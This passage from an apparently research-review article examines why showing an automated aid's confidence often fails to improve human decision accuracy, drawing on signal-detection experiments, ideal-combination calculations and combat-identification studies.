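| Helicopter landing sites | 25 seconds or no limit | No |
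| Wildfire, stay or leave | With and without time pressure | Yes |
| Flood routes | No limit | Yes |
| Marines' memory of a map | Five minutes | Yes |
| Marines' battle problems | No limit | No |
| Labels or hovering | Paused at decision points | Yes |

The clearest reading times come from students naming one of three levels shown on Price's pie charts. The comparison of pies with meshes used brief scenes that limited how long people could look, but its results cover reliance and sensitivity, not reading time. Players in the missile-defence game fired earlier when they could see probabilities, but they may have been more willing to act rather than faster at reading the display.

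The need for better measurements is growing. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (August 2025) describes work to add aided target recognition to small drones so that squads can detect targets faster. Soldiers currently watch the drones' video themselves, often for long periods.

Some of the missing evidence may already exist. In the experiment by Gardony and colleagues, a coding fault added a variable delay of about one second to response times for distant figures, so the researchers left response times out of their analysis. But the fault did not affect nearby figures, so they could still compare response times for the box, the bar and the dots on those. The headset also recorded where soldiers were looking, which might show how long they spent on the bar or the dots and how often they answered without looking at either.

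## Why can a readable format leave accuracy unchanged?

In several of the experiments described so far, people could read a confidence display but decided no better. The most direct test is Bartlett and McCarley's *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019). Participants judged whether images of random dots were mainly blue or mainly orange, with or without an aid that was right 93% of the time. In the first two experiments, the aid gave its answer with a raw value, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, or a confidence rating. In the third, it gave a verbal expression of confidence, with or without a spatial cue. Performance was similar in every format and well below the ideal.

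The study followed up a puzzle from three earlier experiments in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017). Each pixel in a picture had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Each person judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with the aid. A message such as "Orange 2.14" appeared for one second before the picture, which stayed on the screen until the person answered. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time and that a higher number meant it was more likely to be right. In the second experiment, the message had no number.

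| Experiment (36 people analysed in each) | Orange pictures called "orange", alone and with aid | Blue pictures called "orange", alone and with aid | d′, alone and with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: answer and number | 82%, 90% | 14%, 10% | 2.0, 2.6 |
| 2: answer only | 83%, 89% | 13%, 8% | 2.1, 2.6 |
| 3: answer and number, with points for accuracy | 82%, 90% | 14%, 10% | 2.0, 2.6 |

The sensitivities in the last column come from the average rates in the other two columns. People using the aid were correct about 90% of the time, less often than if they had ignored the pictures and copied the aid. The number made no detectable difference.

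One possible reason is that participants didn't understand the number, because nobody had explained its scale. For an aid this accurate, a value of 0.37 means odds of 3 to 1, or 75% confidence. A value of 1.22 means 39 to 1, or 97.5%, and 2.14 means about 600 to 1. The obscure scale was probably not the whole problem, though, because likelihood ratios and confidence ratings didn't solve it in the 2019 experiments.

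### How well could a person and an aid do together?

To know how much a better format could add, one needs to know the best result a person and an aid could reach together. Suppose each has independent evidence about the picture, and the evidence for blue and for orange follows two bell curves of equal width. The ideal method is to add the two pieces of evidence, weighting each by the sensitivity of its source. The sensitivity of the team is then

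d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)²)

If a person alone is right 77% of the time (d′ = 1.5) and an aid is right 93% of the time (d′ = 2.95), the ideal weights put the blue and orange curves 1.5² + 2.95² = 10.95 apart. The width of each curve is the square root of that distance, 3.31. Dividing the distance by the width gives a team d′ of 3.31, so the team is right about 95% of the time if blue and orange are equally common and the person leans towards neither.

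A user who always follows the aid is right on 93% of pictures. The ideal user would override it on only about five pictures in 100, correcting roughly three of its seven errors and adding one new error. Even a perfect format could therefore raise accuracy by only two percentage points over always following the aid.

Showing confidence can improve accuracy more when the aid is less accurate. The table compares three policies for the same person, who is right 77% of the time. The third column assumes that the aid gives only its answer, and the last column assumes that it also shows its exact confidence.

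| Aid's accuracy | Always follow the aid | Best use of its answer alone | Best use of its answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 93% | 93.5% | 95% |
| 85% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 77% | 77% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

When an aid is correct 77% of the time, a person who combines the evidence well gains more than eight percentage points in accuracy over simply following the aid. Most of this gain comes from using the aid's answer properly, and its confidence adds only about two points at any of the accuracies considered here. Differences between formats will usually be even smaller, because even a clumsy format conveys some of the confidence.

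These figures apply when the person's evidence is independent of the aid's, which the experimenters could guarantee because they simulated the aid. If the person's errors in the first example had a correlation of about 0.5 with the aid's, the person's view would add nothing, and the best policy would be to follow the aid every time.

### Which strategies match what people did?

The ceiling can't explain the whole result, since people scored about three points below the aid. To find out what strategy people were using, Bartlett and McCarley compared participants' sensitivity (d′) in the 2017 experiments with the predictions of seven strategies. The third column below shows the result of applying each strategy to the 77% person and 93% aid. The last column shows how far each strategy's prediction was above or below participants' d′ across all three experiments.

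| Strategy | What the person does | Correct in the example | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weighting | Adds both pieces of evidence, with more weight on the better source | 95% | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Adds them with equal weight | 94% | +0.92 |
| Ideal cutoff | Uses only the aid's answer, and shifts their own cutoff by the right amount | 93.5% | +0.69 |
| Either one | Answers "orange" if either the person or the aid does | 85% | +0.46 |
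| Best decides | Always follows whichever is more accurate | 93% | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid on a random 93% of pictures and their own judgement on the rest | 92% | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles every disagreement at random | 85% | −0.27 |

(The "either one" rule gets as many pictures right as the coin flip but has a higher d′, because nearly all its errors are false alarms.)

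Probability matching came closest, and a designer who knows the sensitivity of a person and an aid could use it to roughly forecast their joint performance. But people probably weren't doing it, because they were much less inclined to agree with the aid than probability matching predicts, whether the aid answered "orange" or "blue". None of the seven strategies matched both the sensitivity and the bias.

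Two more flexible accounts fitted better, and about equally well. In one, people shift their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough. In the other, people who disagree with the aid defer to it at random, each at their own rate. The second account fitted the data only if these rates were spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first because they thought it unlikely that people would have no common tendency.

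People shifted their cutoffs about half as far as an ideal user would. Measured by c, the ideal cutoffs averaged 1.19 on either side of neutral, while people's were 0.54 on one side and 0.60 on the other. When an aid is right 93% of the time, an ideal user should treat the odds that its answer is right as about 13 to 1. People shifted as if the odds were about 3.5 to 1, which would suit an aid that is right 78% of the time.

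Later work suggests that people use both strategies. In *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), people classified numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. In the best-fitting model, a person chose at random on each trial between shifting the cutoff and deferring to the aid. If so, a clear confidence value can help only on the trials where the person weighs the advice instead of deferring to it.

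Wrong advice has some effect even on people who reject it. In an air traffic control task described in *Automated decision aids*, people who answered correctly despite wrong advice took longer than they did on matched trials without an aid. Advice influenced choices more when the aid was 95% reliable than when it was 75% reliable, so people respond to an aid's quality, though the dot experiments suggest that they respond too little.

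### Was the calculation too hard?

To follow the ideal strategy, a person would need to know how well they judge these pictures on their own, how good the aid is and what its numbers mean, and then compute a weighted average for every picture. Bartlett and McCarley doubt that this difficulty explains the result, because equal weighting does nearly as well as ideal weighting and requires no such knowledge.

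They also suggest a simpler rule of following the aid when its confidence is high and trusting oneself when it is low. For the person who is right 77% of the time, the best boundary is a confidence of 77%. The aid's confidence is below that on about 12% of pictures. With this rule, that person would get just over 94% right, gaining most of the benefit of ideal weighting.

People did no better than if they had never seen the number, which suggests that they ignored it. Bartlett and McCarley tentatively suggest that people were avoiding extra work, since reading and remembering a number takes immediate effort on every trial but helps only occasionally. The aid's confidence was above 95% on about 70% of the pictures and below 75% on only about 10%, so someone who skipped the number would rarely have noticed any harm.

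McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid that showed its certainty were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. If people can combine judgements with one another, the arithmetic of combining them is probably not the main obstacle. But two people can also discuss a case, which a person can't do with an aid that only displays a reading such as "Orange 2.14".

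### Using the confidence without gaining from it

People can also read the confidence and act on it without becoming more accurate. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these words meant 90% and 60%, which matched how often the aid was right.

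| | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 88% | 73% | 1.99 |
| Confidence shown, all missions | 89% | 72% | 1.98 |
| "Highly confident" missions | 91% | 64% | 1.80 |
| "Somewhat confident" missions | 87% | 74% | 1.87 |

The students used the words. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they accepted its advice less readily and took longer to decide. But this made them reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, and they did about as well as the students who never saw the words.

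Even a perfect user would have gained little from seeing the aid's confidence levels. In practice trials without the aid, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time. A person with that ability, and with evidence independent of the aid's, could get about 86.5% of missions right knowing only that the aid was 75% reliable, and about 88% with the two confidence levels. With 131 people, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of one or two percentage points.

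In half of the missions, the aid also showed how it had calculated each vehicle's scores, and this did help. Students could see when it had failed to account for something such as rain on the route. Seeing the calculations raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15 and sped up correct decisions, but it also increased students' tendency to agree with the aid. The calculation can show what is wrong with a recommendation, whereas a confidence level of 60% indicates only that something may be wrong.

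Tatasciore and colleagues compare their result with the benefit that McGuirl and Sarter found for pilots in icy conditions. In the flight simulator, high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. Suppose 70% of the advice carried high confidence, which roughly reproduces that aid's overall reliability, and the pilot had two possible responses and no other evidence. A pilot who always followed the aid would be right about 70% of the time, but doing the opposite whenever confidence was low would raise that to about 85%.

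The same pilot would gain nothing from the labels in the vehicle task, because even "somewhat confident" advice is more likely to be right than wrong. Both confidence levels therefore support following the advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the studies that found benefits gave people another task at the same time. Busy people have less opportunity to check advice and so depend more on its stated confidence. This is plausible, but the student pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe also had a second task and gained nothing from graded alerts.

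### Practice, feedback and better aids

Ordinary practice doesn't seem to fix the problem. In the 2017 dot experiments, people practiced on 50 pictures with the aid and learned after every answer whether they were right. The third experiment also awarded points for correct answers and deducted them for wrong ones. The aid raised d′ by 0.58 in that experiment and by 0.48 in the first, a difference well within the margin of error. The students who chose vehicles also received feedback after each mission and could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

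This feedback may have been the wrong kind. Seeing "Correct" after a single picture doesn't show people that they override the aid too often, because overriding sometimes works. It might be more useful to show them that the aid was right on 40 of the last 50 pictures where they disagreed with it, but none of these experiments tested that.

Telling people how often an aid errs has had mixed results. In the combat identification experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately. But *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, in which people looked for mines in images, found that knowing how many false alarms to expect did not significantly improve detection. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns bias and the second sensitivity.

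A better aid can even leave people further from the best possible performance. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied the reliability of an aid and the difficulty of the task among 127 people. The shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people should rely on the aid most. They did not increase their reliance enough as the aid improved or their own evidence got worse.

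*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) found that people searching luggage with an aid also fell far short of the ideal, and did much worse relative to it than people in more abstract tasks, such as those using coloured dots. This makes it harder to dismiss the underuse of aids as a peculiarity of dull laboratory tasks, which matters for generalising the null result, but it doesn't show that format is irrelevant to baggage screening.

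### Why did format matter in combat identification?

Neyedli and colleagues found that people relied on an aid more appropriately when its confidence was part of the identification symbol, and that they told targets apart better with a random mesh than with a pie. Their experiments differed from the dot experiments in several ways.

| | Dot pictures | Simulated combat |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the display | In 2017, one second with no picture to judge | While engaging targets, or in a brief view of a scene |
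| What differed between formats | How the aid expressed its confidence | Pie or mesh, and one symbol or two |
| Accuracy of the aid | 93% overall, and usually very confident | Several displayed levels of reliability |
| Main measures | Sensitivity of person and aid together | Response bias compared with the ideal, and sensitivity |

The most important difference between the two tasks may be how much time people had. In simulated combat, a format that was quicker to read would have left more time for the target. In the 2017 dot task, people could read the advice before they had anything to judge, then study the picture for as long as they liked, so saving reading time would not have helped them.

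The combat experiments also tested position by comparing integrated displays with separated ones, whereas the dot experiments compared only ways of expressing the same confidence. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people skip the confidence to save effort. If so, an integrated symbol is a sensible remedy, but changing "2.14" to "39:1" leaves the number just as easy to skip.

The variation in the aid's accuracy probably mattered too. In the second combat experiment, the mesh helped in cases where the aid's reliability was low. An aid that gives most of its answers with more than 95% confidence produces few such cases, so any benefit in them would barely change the average.

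Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. If the 77% person with the 93% aid in the earlier example shifts the cutoff half as far as they should, they will get about 91% of pictures right. A format that closed a quarter of the remaining gap would raise this to about 92% and increase d′ by less than 0.2. A study could miss such a change if it measured only overall sensitivity, but might detect it by measuring the cutoff directly.

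The dot experiments make a large benefit from the number unlikely, but they were too small to rule out a moderate one. The aid helped slightly more in the second experiment, without the number, than in the first, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.27 in favour of the number to 0.41 against it. In theory, ideal weighting would beat the ideal cutoff by only 0.31. Stronger evidence that people wasted the number is that they performed far below what they could have achieved without it. Bartlett and McCarley were suitably cautious in 2019, concluding only that new formats are unlikely to "dramatically improve" the use of such aids.

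The positive results could also be partly due to chance. The combat experiments tested two features of the display on more than one measure, and the two advantages appeared on different measures. A significant result from a small experiment also tends to exaggerate the true effect. Repeating the four-display comparison exactly, but with more people, would be more informative than arguing further about why the studies disagree.

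So far, the null result seems limited to tasks in which people have time to read the confidence and the formats differ only in how they express it. In those tasks, most of the loss in accuracy comes from people giving the advice too little weight, which a more readable number doesn't correct. The stock-buying experiments fit this pattern, since finer steps improved decisions but the format made little difference. So does the wildfire experiment in which the format mattered mainly when people were rushed. That experiment is especially useful because both outcomes came from the same task, so differences between laboratories can't explain the contrast.
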